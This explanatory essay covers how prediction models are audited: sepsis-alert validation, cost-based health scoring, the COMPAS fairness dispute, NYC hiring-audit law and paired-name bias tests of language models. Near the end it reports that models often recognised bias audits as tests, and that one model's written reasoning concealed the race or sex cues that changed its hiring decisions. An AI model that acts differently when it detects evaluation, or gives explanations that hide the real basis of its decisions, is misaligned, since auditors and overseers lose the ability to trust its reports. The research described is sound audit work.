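The 60% figure also excludes some patients. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42% of cases there. A prediction may be of little use for someone who arrives with obvious sepsis, but a hospital that expects the model to catch 60% of all its cases is likely to overestimate its performance.

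### Checking the groups

Wong and colleagues also compared results by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found that the model's performance in each group closely followed how common sepsis was in that group. They reported each group's sepsis rate, typical score and AUROC, but these figures don't measure how many cases the model misses in a group once the hospital has chosen a cut-off.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) give those figures for three Boston-area hospitals in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. They tested the new version without local retraining, at the cut-off of 25 that Epic recommends for an initial evaluation. For patients under 34, the AUROC was 0.87, slightly above the overall 0.86. But the model caught only 19 of the 54 sepsis cases in this group, or 35%, compared with 67% among patients over 69. The older group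 had 32 false alarms per 100 patients without sepsis, compared with fewer than 1 per 100 in the youngest group. An audit of AUROC alone would have missed these differences, as it would have for the chest X-ray models in Boston.

The differences by race were smaller. Among patients without sepsis, the model raised about 15 false alarms per 100 White patients and 6 per 100 Black patients. It caught 63% of sepsis cases among White patients and 60% among Black patients, but the second figure is based on only 77 cases and has a margin of error of about 11 points. Tuttle and colleagues describe performance as similar across races, but their data can't rule out a substantial difference in missed cases.

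### One model, several scores

A model that updates its score every 15 minutes can produce hundreds of predictions for one patient, and researchers have to decide how to count them. Tuttle and colleagues compared two methods on the same 31,951 hospital stays. In the first, they used the highest score from each stay, but for patients with sepsis they considered only the eight hours before it began. This gave an AUROC of 0.86, and 14.5% of flagged stays involved sepsis. In the second, they tested repeatedly, starting two hours after admission, whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. This gave an average AUROC of 0.62, and about 4% of alerts were right.

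Tuttle and colleagues argue that the first method overstates the model's accuracy. Researchers can choose the eight hours before sepsis only because they know when it began, and the method ignores false alarms that these patients had earlier. Patients without sepsis also stay a median of only 4.7 hours, so they have little time to produce a high score. The second method is closer to what a doctor experiences, but it depends on choices such as the eight-hour window. Because it scores each hour after admission separately, it also leaves out any accuracy the model gains from the fact that sepsis usually appears soon after arrival.

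Wong and colleagues found a smaller drop, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.85 when they counted individual predictions and looked 12 hours ahead. Their models had been retrained locally, and they calculated the AUROC differently, so the two results don't contradict each other. Staff at their sites would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each one that correctly predicted sepsis within 12 hours.

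Hospitals often silence repeat alerts to reduce this burden. In the Boston data, silencing alerts for eight hours after each one reduced the AUROC to 0.53. Tuttle and colleagues think early false alarms were suppressing useful later alerts. The model was the same, so a hospital needs to test the whole alert system its staff will use.

A model's measured accuracy also depends on which patients are included. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran a locally trained copy of the new version on 198,494 encounters at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system, without showing the scores to staff. The AUROC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department. The overall figure included the 68% of patients who went home from the emergency department, very few of whom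 had sepsis. Much of the model's apparent accuracy came from distinguishing very sick people from people well enough to go home, which doctors can often do unaided.

This may also help explain why the AUROC differed between the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied. The typical stay was 0.2 days at Emory and MetroHealth, where the AUROC was highest, compared with about a day at Michigan and Oregon. Wong and colleagues themselves emphasise that Michigan and Oregon treat more complex patients, and that more sepsis there begins after admission, when it is harder to predict.

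Dutta and colleagues then changed the definition of sepsis. Under the definition used to train the model, which is based on signs of infection and organ damage, 2.9% of encounters involved sepsis. Under a definition based on Medicare's rules for hospital quality, 1.2% did, and the AUROC rose to 0.94. Under a public health definition, 2.0% did, and the AUROC was 0.85. A vendor and a critic could therefore correctly quote quite different figures for the same scores on the same patients.

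### Why a good held-out score may not carry over

Earlier research found several ways a model can pass a held-out test and fail elsewhere. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues studied networks that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. They found that a network could identify almost perfectly which hospital an X-ray came from. When they trained networks on images from two hospitals with very different pneumonia rates, the networks did well on new images from those hospitals but worse on images from a third.

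Suppose two hospitals each contribute 1,000 X-rays, with 300 cases of pneumonia at one and 20 at the other. A model that used only this shortcut, recognising the hospital and giving every X-ray from the first a higher score, would have an AUROC of 0.76. If we pick one X-ray with pneumonia and one without at random, the model ranks them correctly 55% of the time and gives them the same score 43% of the time, which counts as half right. Its AUROC would be about the same on held-out X-rays from these two hospitals, however many were tested. At a third hospital, where every X-ray would get the same score, its AUROC would be 0.5.

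Researchers repeated the mistake during the pandemic. In many training sets for COVID-19 detection, the positive and negative X-rays came from different sources. In 2021, Alex DeGrave and colleagues showed that networks trained this way did almost perfectly on held-out images and much worse on images from other hospitals. The networks appeared to rely partly on text markers at the edges of the images and on how the patients were positioned. Testing at another hospital would not expose a shortcut that works everywhere, such as recognising the portable X-ray machines that hospitals use for their sickest patients.

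A second problem is leakage, which occurs when training or test data contain information that the model would not have in real use. For example, the same patient may appear in both the training and test sets, or an input may be recorded only after the diagnosis. In 2023, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reported leakage in about 300 papers across 17 scientific fields. They also corrected the errors in studies claiming that complex models predicted civil war better than older statistical methods, and the advantage disappeared.

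The antibiotic orders in Epic's first model are a borderline case. This information is available when the model makes a prediction, but by then the doctor has already acted. Researchers can test for this by keeping only the scores from before the doctor's first response. Wong and colleagues did so for the new version, using the earliest order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, and the AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Dutta and colleagues found no drop when they kept only scores from before antibiotic or culture orders. But when they kept only scores from before the first lactate test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Another measure of accuracy, based on precision, improved at the same time, so the remaining patients may have been a different mix. The new version seems to depend less on doctors' suspicions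 than the first, but it may still depend on them at some hospitals.

A third problem can arise even when the data contain no mistakes. In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues trained sets of models that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. The models did about equally well on held-out data but behaved differently from one another under new conditions. Some detected eye disease in photographs of the retina, and their accuracy varied more from model to model on photographs from a camera type missing from the training data. D'Amour and colleagues called this underspecification, because the training data and the held-out score do not determine which of many possible rules the developer ends up with.

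Two models that each misread 8% of held-out cases may be wrong about entirely different patients, in which case they disagree on 16% of cases. If the kind of patient that only the first model misreads makes up 30% of cases at another hospital, that model's error rate there would be at least 30%, while the second model might do as well as before. The developer could not have used the held-out test to choose between them, because their error rates on it were the same.

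This weakens the argument from reliability. Robustness analysis, one of Durán and Formanek's four sources of evidence, tests whether models with substantially different designs agree. The models in D'Amour's experiments behaved differently under new conditions even though they shared a design. A developer who reports the score of a single trained model has therefore not provided this kind of evidence. Training several copies and comparing them under new conditions would at least show whether the training data had determined how the model behaves there.

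### How far a validation result reaches

A hospital that does not know the pattern inside a model can still measure the model's errors on local patients, compare it with another model and choose a cut-off that suits the staff. The outside studies of Epic's first model also showed that the company's accuracy figures did not hold at any of the 11 sites.

The first version had an average AUROC of 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70), but that average does not predict how well it will perform at another hospital. The interval describes the uncertainty in the average, and five of the 11 sites fell outside it. Patel and colleagues attribute at least 93% of the variation in each tool's results to real differences between studies and the rest to chance. They recommend that a hospital run a model silently on its own patients before showing the scores to staff.

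Comparing many sites can give some idea of where a model works, even if nobody examines its internal workings. The evidence that Epic's new version does better when sepsis begins before admission came from such a comparison. But four health systems are too few to easily separate the possible causes of differences in performance, since the two with the lowest AUROC had more complex patients, longer stays and more sepsis. Comparing more sites would help, as would knowing which inputs raise the score.

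Using a model can also change the data that researchers use to judge it. In the study by Wong and colleagues, doctors saw the alerts and may have responded by ordering a culture and antibiotics, both of which the study's definition of sepsis requires. An alert could therefore make a case more likely to count as sepsis and the model look more accurate. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that the new version replaced an existing alert and that sepsis rates did not change after it arrived. Silent tests like those at Mass General Brigham and in the Boston-area hospitals avoid the problem.

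The comparison with drugs is weakest on benefits. A drug trial measures what happens to patients who take the drug, while a validation study measures how well a model's scores match what happened to patients, whether or not the model affected their care. A model could predict sepsis accurately and help nobody, because the doctors already knew or had stopped reading the alerts. Wong and colleagues say that their study was not designed to measure effects on outcomes such as death. By the drug argument's own standard, Epic's model still needs a trial that compares patients whose doctors see the alerts with patients whose doctors don't. Nobody would need to understand the model to run such a trial.

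Even a reliable prediction does not determine what a doctor should do. Durán and Jongsma describe an algorithm that detects a higher risk of sepsis in a premature baby. To keep the baby safe, one doctor gives antibiotics immediately, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Durán and Jongsma conclude that trusting the prediction is not enough to justify acting on it. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of their arguments compelling but still see reasons to fear such systems.

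A validation result can also go out of date. Dutta and colleagues saw no decline in accuracy over nearly six months, which is reassuring, but a hospital may use a model for years. If a hospital knew that its model relied heavily on lactate tests, it would know to recheck the model after changing its rules for ordering them. Without knowing what the model relies on, it has to treat any change in its laboratory, software or patients as a possible reason to repeat the validation.

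## Records of how people were treated

An organisation that already uses a model usually has records of the model's scores, the decisions that followed and what happened to people afterwards. An auditor can compare these records across groups without examining how the model works. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil defends audits that do only this. If two groups with the same score have different outcomes, the score means different things for them. If one group has more wrong decisions, the model's errors harm that group more. Both comparisons depend on which outcome the auditor chooses, and an auditor who chooses the wrong one can pass a model that treats a group badly.

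### A score that predicted spending

Many American health systems run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs. Places are expensive, so the systems use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one of the most widely used products at a large academic hospital, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015.

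The model used a patient's insurance claims from one year, including diagnoses, medications and costs, to predict the total cost of care in the next. It did not use race. The hospital automatically selected patients for the programme if their scores were at or above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. The model's label (the outcome it learned to predict) was spending, which served as a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for health need.

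The model predicted its label, spending, well for both groups. Its scores were roughly calibrated across them, meaning that Black and white patients with the same score had about the same average spending. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. At the median score, the averages were $5,147 and $4,995.

Obermeyer and colleagues got a very different result when they compared the same scores with patients' health. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol, than white patients.

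The two results are compatible because the health system spent an average of $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Every patient in the study had insurance, so lack of coverage cannot explain the difference. The researchers suggest that poorer patients find it harder to travel to appointments or take time off work, and that distrust and doctors' biases may also reduce the care Black patients receive.

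Comparing the model's predictions with actual spending could not have exposed the problem. Suppose two patients have the same illnesses, but the white patient will cost $8,000 next year and the Black patient $6,200. Even a perfect predictor of spending would give the white patient the higher score, and that score would be correct when checked against spending. Testing more patients, hospitals or subgroups would only confirm that the model predicts spending accurately.

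The researchers found the pattern because they could link each score to the patient's medical record. They knew where to look for the cause because they knew what the model had learned to predict. None of their comparisons required the model's weights. When they contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own commercially insured patients and found the same pattern, so it already had the data to discover the problem.

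To see how much the label mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models in the same way on the hospital's data, changing only the outcome each model predicted. Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label | Share of all spending | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
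|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting health instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group, to 26.7%, but made predictions of spending less accurate. The paper's best-known estimate is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. That estimate comes from a simulation that replaces healthier white patients with sicker Black ones, using illness recorded in the year being predicted, which no model would have in advance. The 26.7% figure is therefore a better guide to what a new label would achieve.

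Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. The share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked patients at random within each score band. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health in each band would have raised the share to 26.9%.

The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health and cost. Under the old label, Black patients in the manufacturer's national data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The new label reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

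A count of chronic conditions is a proxy too. It gives mild high blood pressure the same weight as heart failure, and it includes only illnesses that a doctor has diagnosed. If Black patients are less likely to be diagnosed, the true gap is larger than the study found. The count also measures how ill people are, while the programme is meant for those who would benefit most. Health systems assume that the sickest patients are the ones who would benefit most.

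### The dispute over COMPAS

In the hospital study, people could agree that the programme was meant to serve health and that spending was a poor measure of health. Sometimes people agree on which outcome to predict but still disagree about whether a model is fair. The standard example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing another crime. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced a new criminal charge within two years. They treated anyone with a medium or high score as flagged for reoffending.

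| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Charged again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate: flagged, among those not charged again | 45% | 23% |
| Miss rate: not flagged, among those charged again | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value: charged again, among those flagged | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the error rates. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to be flagged as higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were more likely to go unflagged. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a flag was about equally reliable for both groups. Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues found that individual scores were also close to calibrated. Among defendants who scored 7, for example, 61% of Black and 60% of white defendants reoffended.

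ProPublica and Northpointe both had correct figures but used different standards of fairness. ProPublica wanted error-rate parity, meaning the same false positive rate and miss rate for each group. Northpointe wanted flagged people to be equally likely to have the predicted outcome, whichever group they belonged to. In 2017, the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed that an imperfect tool cannot meet both standards when the groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of people who go on to have the outcome.

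Suppose a tool has a positive predictive value of 0.7 and a miss rate of 30% in each of two groups, but 50% of group A reoffends and 30% of group B does.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged correctly (70% of those who reoffend) | 350 | 210 |
| All flags, if 70% are correct | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged wrongly | 150 | 90 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
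| False positive rate | 150 of 500, or 30% | 90 of 700, or about 13% |

Nothing in the table leaves room for choice. Once we fix the base rate, the miss rate and the positive predictive value, the false positive rate follows. Chouldechova's formula, with p for the base rate, PPV for positive predictive value and FNR for the miss rate, is

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

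A developer could set the false positive rate at 30% for both groups and keep the miss rate at 30%. In group B, the tool would then flag 210 people correctly and 210 wrongly. A flag would be right 70% of the time in group A and 50% of the time in group B, so a judge who treated all flags alike would be too harsh on group B.

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result in 2016 for scores that express a probability, with no cut-off. If such a score is calibrated, 20% of the people who score 0.2 reoffend, and so on for every score. A group's scores must therefore add up to the number of its members who reoffend, which is 500 in group A and 300 in group B. Suppose that people who reoffend have an average score of 0.7 in both groups. In group A they account for 350 of the 500 points, which leaves 150 for the 500 people who don't reoffend, an average of 0.30.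 In group B they account for 210 of the 300 points, which leaves 90 for 700 people, an average of about 0.13. Both averages can match across the groups only if the base rates are equal or the score predicts perfectly. Even meeting all the conditions approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

Unequal false positive rates therefore don't by themselves show that a model is defective. Some difference was unavoidable if a flag was to mean the same thing for everyone. False positive rates can also change even if the model stays the same. ProPublica's data include 1,795 Black defendants who faced no new charge, and COMPAS flagged 805 of them. If the police had arrested another 1,000 Black people who posed little risk, and COMPAS had flagged none of them, the rate would have fallen from 45% to 29% without improving anyone's treatment.

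As the hospital study shows, calibration guarantees only that a given score corresponds to the same rate of the recorded outcome in each group. For COMPAS, that outcome is a new charge, and Obermeyer and colleagues point out that recorded crime partly reflects how closely the police watch a group. If police charge Black people more often for the same behaviour, a score calibrated for charges will overstate how much crime Black defendants commit. The base rates in the table would be wrong for the same reason.

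The consequences of a flag determine which measure matters more. If a flag leads to jail, a high false positive rate means many people lose their freedom needlessly, and ProPublica's complaint is strong even though some gap is mathematically inevitable. One response is to change what happens to people with high scores, for example by sending them reminders of court dates instead of jailing them. That would reduce the harm of a false alarm without requiring the tool to meet incompatible conditions.

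### Outcomes that nobody observes

The calculations so far assume that the auditor knows what happened to everyone, but the decision itself often prevents the auditor from finding out. A court learns whether defendants return for trial only if it releases them, an employer sees the work only of people it hires, and a bank sees repayments only from people it lends to. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

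Suppose a bank approves 600 of 1,000 loan applicants, and 60 of the 600 default. The auditor knows that 10% of approved applicants defaulted, but not how many rejected applicants would have repaid. If the 400 rejected applicants would also have defaulted 10% of the time, the bank wrongly rejected 360 people. If half of them would have defaulted, it wrongly rejected 200. The auditor needs this number to calculate error rates for each group. A sample large enough to measure a gap between groups would not solve the problem, because the bank would still have no repayment records for the people it rejected.

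Rejected people might not have behaved like accepted people with the same records, because a human decision-maker may have seen something that the records omit. For example, judges might release young defendants only if relatives come to court to support them, without recording this. The young people they release may do well because of that support. A model trained on these cases would rate young defendants as safe, and a test on the same kind of cases would confirm that rating.

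The hospital study largely avoided this problem because the hospital recorded spending and illness for patients whether or not they joined the programme. Obermeyer and colleagues still had to check that the programme had not improved its members' health enough to distort the comparison.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, offers a partial solution. The researchers used hundreds of thousands of New York City bail cases from 2008 to 2013, in which judges had to decide whether a defendant was likely to return to court. They trained a model to predict this from the defendant's record and current charges, then asked whether it would have chosen better than the judges. To do this, they compared judges who release more people with judges who release fewer, since the court schedule gives them similar cases.

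For example, suppose that out of 100 similar defendants, a lenient judge releases 90, and 18 of those miss their court date. A strict judge releases 80, and 14 miss theirs. The researchers take the lenient judge's 90 and use the model to select 10 more people to detain. If 7 of those 10 had missed court, 11 of the remaining 80 did too. With 80 people released in each case, 11 miss court under the model's selection and 14 under the strict judge's. These outcomes are known because the lenient judge had released everyone the model selected from.

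This comparison requires judges to receive similar cases, which the researchers could check only for the characteristics in the records. It also requires lenient judges to be no better than strict ones at using what they see in court. In the example, the first 10 defendants counted as detained by the model are the ones the lenient judge chose to detain. If that judge was unusually good at spotting people who would flee, the model would get credit for it.

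The method also can't evaluate releasing anyone whom even the lenient judges detained. For their broader estimates, Kleinberg and colleagues assumed that detained defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same recorded characteristics. On that assumption, the model could have reduced missed court dates by up to 24.7% without detaining more people, or reduced detention by up to 41.9% without more missed dates. The comparison between judges, which requires a weaker assumption, supports the claim that the model ranks risk better than the judges do.

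An auditor can use this approach for loans or hiring if several people make the decisions, differ in how strict they are and receive similar cases. Once a company lets one model decide with one cut-off, the auditor has no lenient decision-maker to learn from. The company would have to accept a few randomly chosen applicants below the cut-off to find out how they do, but a court could hardly release dangerous defendants for this purpose.

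### New York City's compulsory audits

The yearly bias audits under New York City's Local Law 144 avoid the problem of missing outcomes because they do not examine outcomes. The law covers certain automated tools for hiring and promotion. Employers must publish a summary of each audit on their website and tell candidates that they use the tool.

The audit compares decisions across sexes, racial and ethnic groups, and combinations of the two. If a tool selects candidates, the auditor calculates the share of each group selected. If it scores them, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get its impact ratio. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8.

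Since the 1970s, federal agencies have used a ratio below four-fifths as a rule of thumb for evidence of adverse impact. Local Law 144 sets no such limit. According to the National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, the city's guidance says employers don't have to act on the result, however bad it is.

An impact ratio compares how often people from different groups are selected. It doesn't show whether the tool picks good workers or which pattern it uses to pick them. For scoring tools, it may not even reflect who is selected, because it compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, but the employer interviews only the top 20 candidates, 15 of them men. The audit would report a ratio of 1 for women, while the ratio for interviews would be 5/15, or 0.33.

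Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours searching for every audit published under the law between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, and only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published one. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race, alone or combined with sex.

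The ratios are less informative than they look, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and several left out more applicants for this reason than they included. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, and another 50 applicants did not state their sex. The reported ratio for women is 0.9. If those 50 were all women and the tool rejected them, women's selection rate would be 45 of 150, or 0.3, and the ratio would be 0.6. If they were all women and the tool selected them, the ratio would be about 1.27. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such limits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the share of ratios that could have been below 0.8 fell to 28%.

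The rules also let auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so the results may include few or none of the publishing employer's own applicants. Four large employers posted reports that appeared to share some analyses. Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which often removes Native American and Pacific Islander applicants. Cen and Alur add that an auditor may exclude particular time periods, provided the audit discloses this.

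If there are too few real applicants, the auditor can use test data, as 16% of the reports did. The law does not specify where test data should come from, and some auditors produced applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores will usually give every group a ratio near 1 whatever the tool does, so an audit that uses them provides no evidence about the tool.

Most employers have published nothing. In a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for audits from 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 and the required notices to candidates from 13. The others may not have broken the law, because it covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgment. The city's rules define this narrowly. For example, a tool is covered if the employer gives its output more weight than any other criterion. Employers decide for themselves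 whether their tools meet the definition, and outsiders can't check. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance".

The published results are hard to generalise from because an employer with a poor result has a reason to conclude that the law does not apply to its tool. Wright and colleagues found that 96% of the impact ratios in their sample were above 0.8, but the published audits may be a favourable selection, much as a bank's records cover only the customers it accepted.

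In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement ineffective. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. The department relied on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the department.

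The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. The department can seek penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. As of mid-2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law.

The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026) reported that the department also had a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decisions were one of its priorities. The law firm advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. The department now has more capacity to check audits, but the audits still measure the same things.

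State law may now give the results more weight than the city does. In December 2025, New York State amended its human rights law so that an employment practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, even if nobody intended to discriminate. Federal agencies were moving away from such cases after an April 2025 order from President Trump to give them low priority. Under the state law, an employer can defend a tool by showing that it is job-related, that the business needs it and that no less discriminatory alternative would serve. A low impact ratio on a company's website could help a rejected applicant bring a case. This gives employers a reason to fix their tools, but also another reason to decide that they don't need an audit.

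## Tests that change one thing in the input

New York's hiring audits compare different people, so a low impact ratio may reflect a difference in qualifications. A paired-input test avoids this problem by giving the model two inputs that differ in only one detail, such as the applicant's name. If the model consistently accepts the application under one name and rejects it under the other, the name caused the difference. The auditor needs only black-box access and doesn't have to know which decision is right.

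The method began with tests of human employers. In 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published an experiment in which they answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés that had distinctively White or distinctively Black names. Résumés with White names received 50% more callbacks, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. In 2022, Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters reported a gap of 1.6 points from about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes both experiments and repeats the design with language models in place of employers.

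### Building and counting the pairs

The auditor first chooses an attribute and a way to signal it. Gao and colleagues chose race and signalled it with names from the earlier experiments. For each of about 6,000 real job postings, they built four pairs of candidates, giving both members of a pair the same education, work history, age and sex. They showed the model one candidate at a time and required a yes or no answer on whether to offer a phone interview. Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so an auditor has to repeat each question many times or turn the randomness down, as Gao and colleagues did.

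The oldest model they tested was OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023. It gave these answers on 24,024 pairs:

| Decision on the pair | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same answer for both candidates | 22,628 |
| Yes only to the White name | 953 |
| Yes only to the Black name | 443 |

Pairs with the same answer cancel out, so the gap is (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.1 points in favour of White names. If names made no difference, the 1,396 mismatched pairs would split about evenly, like tosses of a fair coin. McNemar's test measures how far they are from an even split:

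(|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) ≈ 186.

Any value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The 95% interval for the gap is 1.8 to 2.4 points, a margin of plus or minus 0.3. Two unrelated samples of 24,024 people each would give a margin of about 0.9 points when acceptance rates are near 50%, because the people in them would differ in many ways besides their names.

### Audits of hiring and lending

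Of the 13 newer models that Gao and colleagues tested, nine significantly favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points, and none significantly favoured White names. Two of the nine results are not significant after correction for the number of models. Of the 12 newer models tested for sex differences, ten favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. The researchers suggest that developers' efforts to train bias out of their models reversed its direction. This is plausible, but they tested only one model from before 2024, GPT-3.5-turbo, so the claim of a reversal depends heavily on that model.

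Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the form of the question changes the result. They sent 40,726 requests to five recent models about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients. Depending on the request, the model rated one person from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision or ranked four people. None of the 36 planned comparisons between racial groups was significant after correction for multiple tests. In hiring, the shares of Black and White names shortlisted differed by 0.2 percentage points, with an interval that included zero. Black names received slightly higher ratings, by about 0.05 points, and Vohra and Ravikiran do not claim that this difference is zero.

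They also planted known gaps in the emergency rankings to test whether their method would detect them. It detected the larger gaps but could not reliably distinguish the smallest ones from zero. The gaps in dispute between earlier studies are that small. Equivalence tests provided stronger evidence, ruling out differences as large as those in an earlier study of charitable aid. This result held for ratings in all three fields, but for rankings only in hiring.

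Models can often detect that they are being tested. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four copies of one application under different names, the result was a tie every time. Asked afterwards what such a request was for, the models called it a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases. The ties may just reflect identical qualifications, since the models also tied copies that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. To hide the test, the researchers mixed applications of different quality and rotated the names so that each race appeared equally often at each quality level. The models then mentioned a fairness test without being asked only 2% of the time.

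Even careful auditors can build pairs that differ in more than the one thing they mean to test. In a side experiment with reworded instructions, Vohra and Ravikiran at first found a rating gap of 0.32 points against Black names. They then noticed these names had ended up on weaker applications. When they compared names on the same applications, the gap shrank to 0.01 points.

Lending audits use the same design. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) wrote 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications, using 15 Black and 15 White names. They matched the applications in each pair on credit score, income, location, loan amount and loan-to-value ratio. They had Google's Gemma-3-12B either approve or deny each application, and measured how strongly its output favored one answer over the other. Neither the approval rates nor this measure differed by race.

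### Adding realistic detail

A short test prompt may leave out whatever triggers the bias. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) first used simple prompts containing a résumé and an instruction not to discriminate. Four open models showed gaps of no more than about 2 points in interview rates. The researchers then added a company's name, job locations and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap in one model, Mistral Small, rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

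The effect was hard to predict. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks deleted the passages praising diversity from Meta's page, but gaps of similar size remained.

The models' written reasons did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which changing the candidate's race or sex changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision, and found that its reasoning never mentioned either. In one case, it recommended interviewing Tamika Williams, citing her 20 years of experience, but rejected Todd Baker, whose résumé was otherwise identical, partly because the format was outdated. An auditor who read only one of these explanations would have had no reason to suspect bias.

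Karvonen and Marks then tried to correct the open models from the inside, which requires white-box access. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged these over prompts about Black people and prompts about White people, and subtracted one average from the other to find a direction associated with race. They did the same for sex. At every layer, they then moved each new input to the midpoint between the two groups along that direction:

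v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

Here v is the original activation, u is the direction scaled to length one, v·u is the input's position along u, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. If Black prompts average 4 along u and White prompts average 2, every input's position becomes 3. The activation's components at right angles to u stay the same.

The correction reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every setting and usually below 1, even though the researchers had found the directions using very different prompts. But it also changed the models' acceptance rates. In the realistic setting, Gemma-3 12B's rose from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the removal of bias, but this can hardly explain all of the increase. Raising the acceptance rate of half the applicants by 12 points to match the other half raises the overall rate by 6 points, so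 even two such gaps, one by race and one by sex, would account for only 12 of the 13.5 points. An employer would need to check whether the corrected model still chose suitable people.

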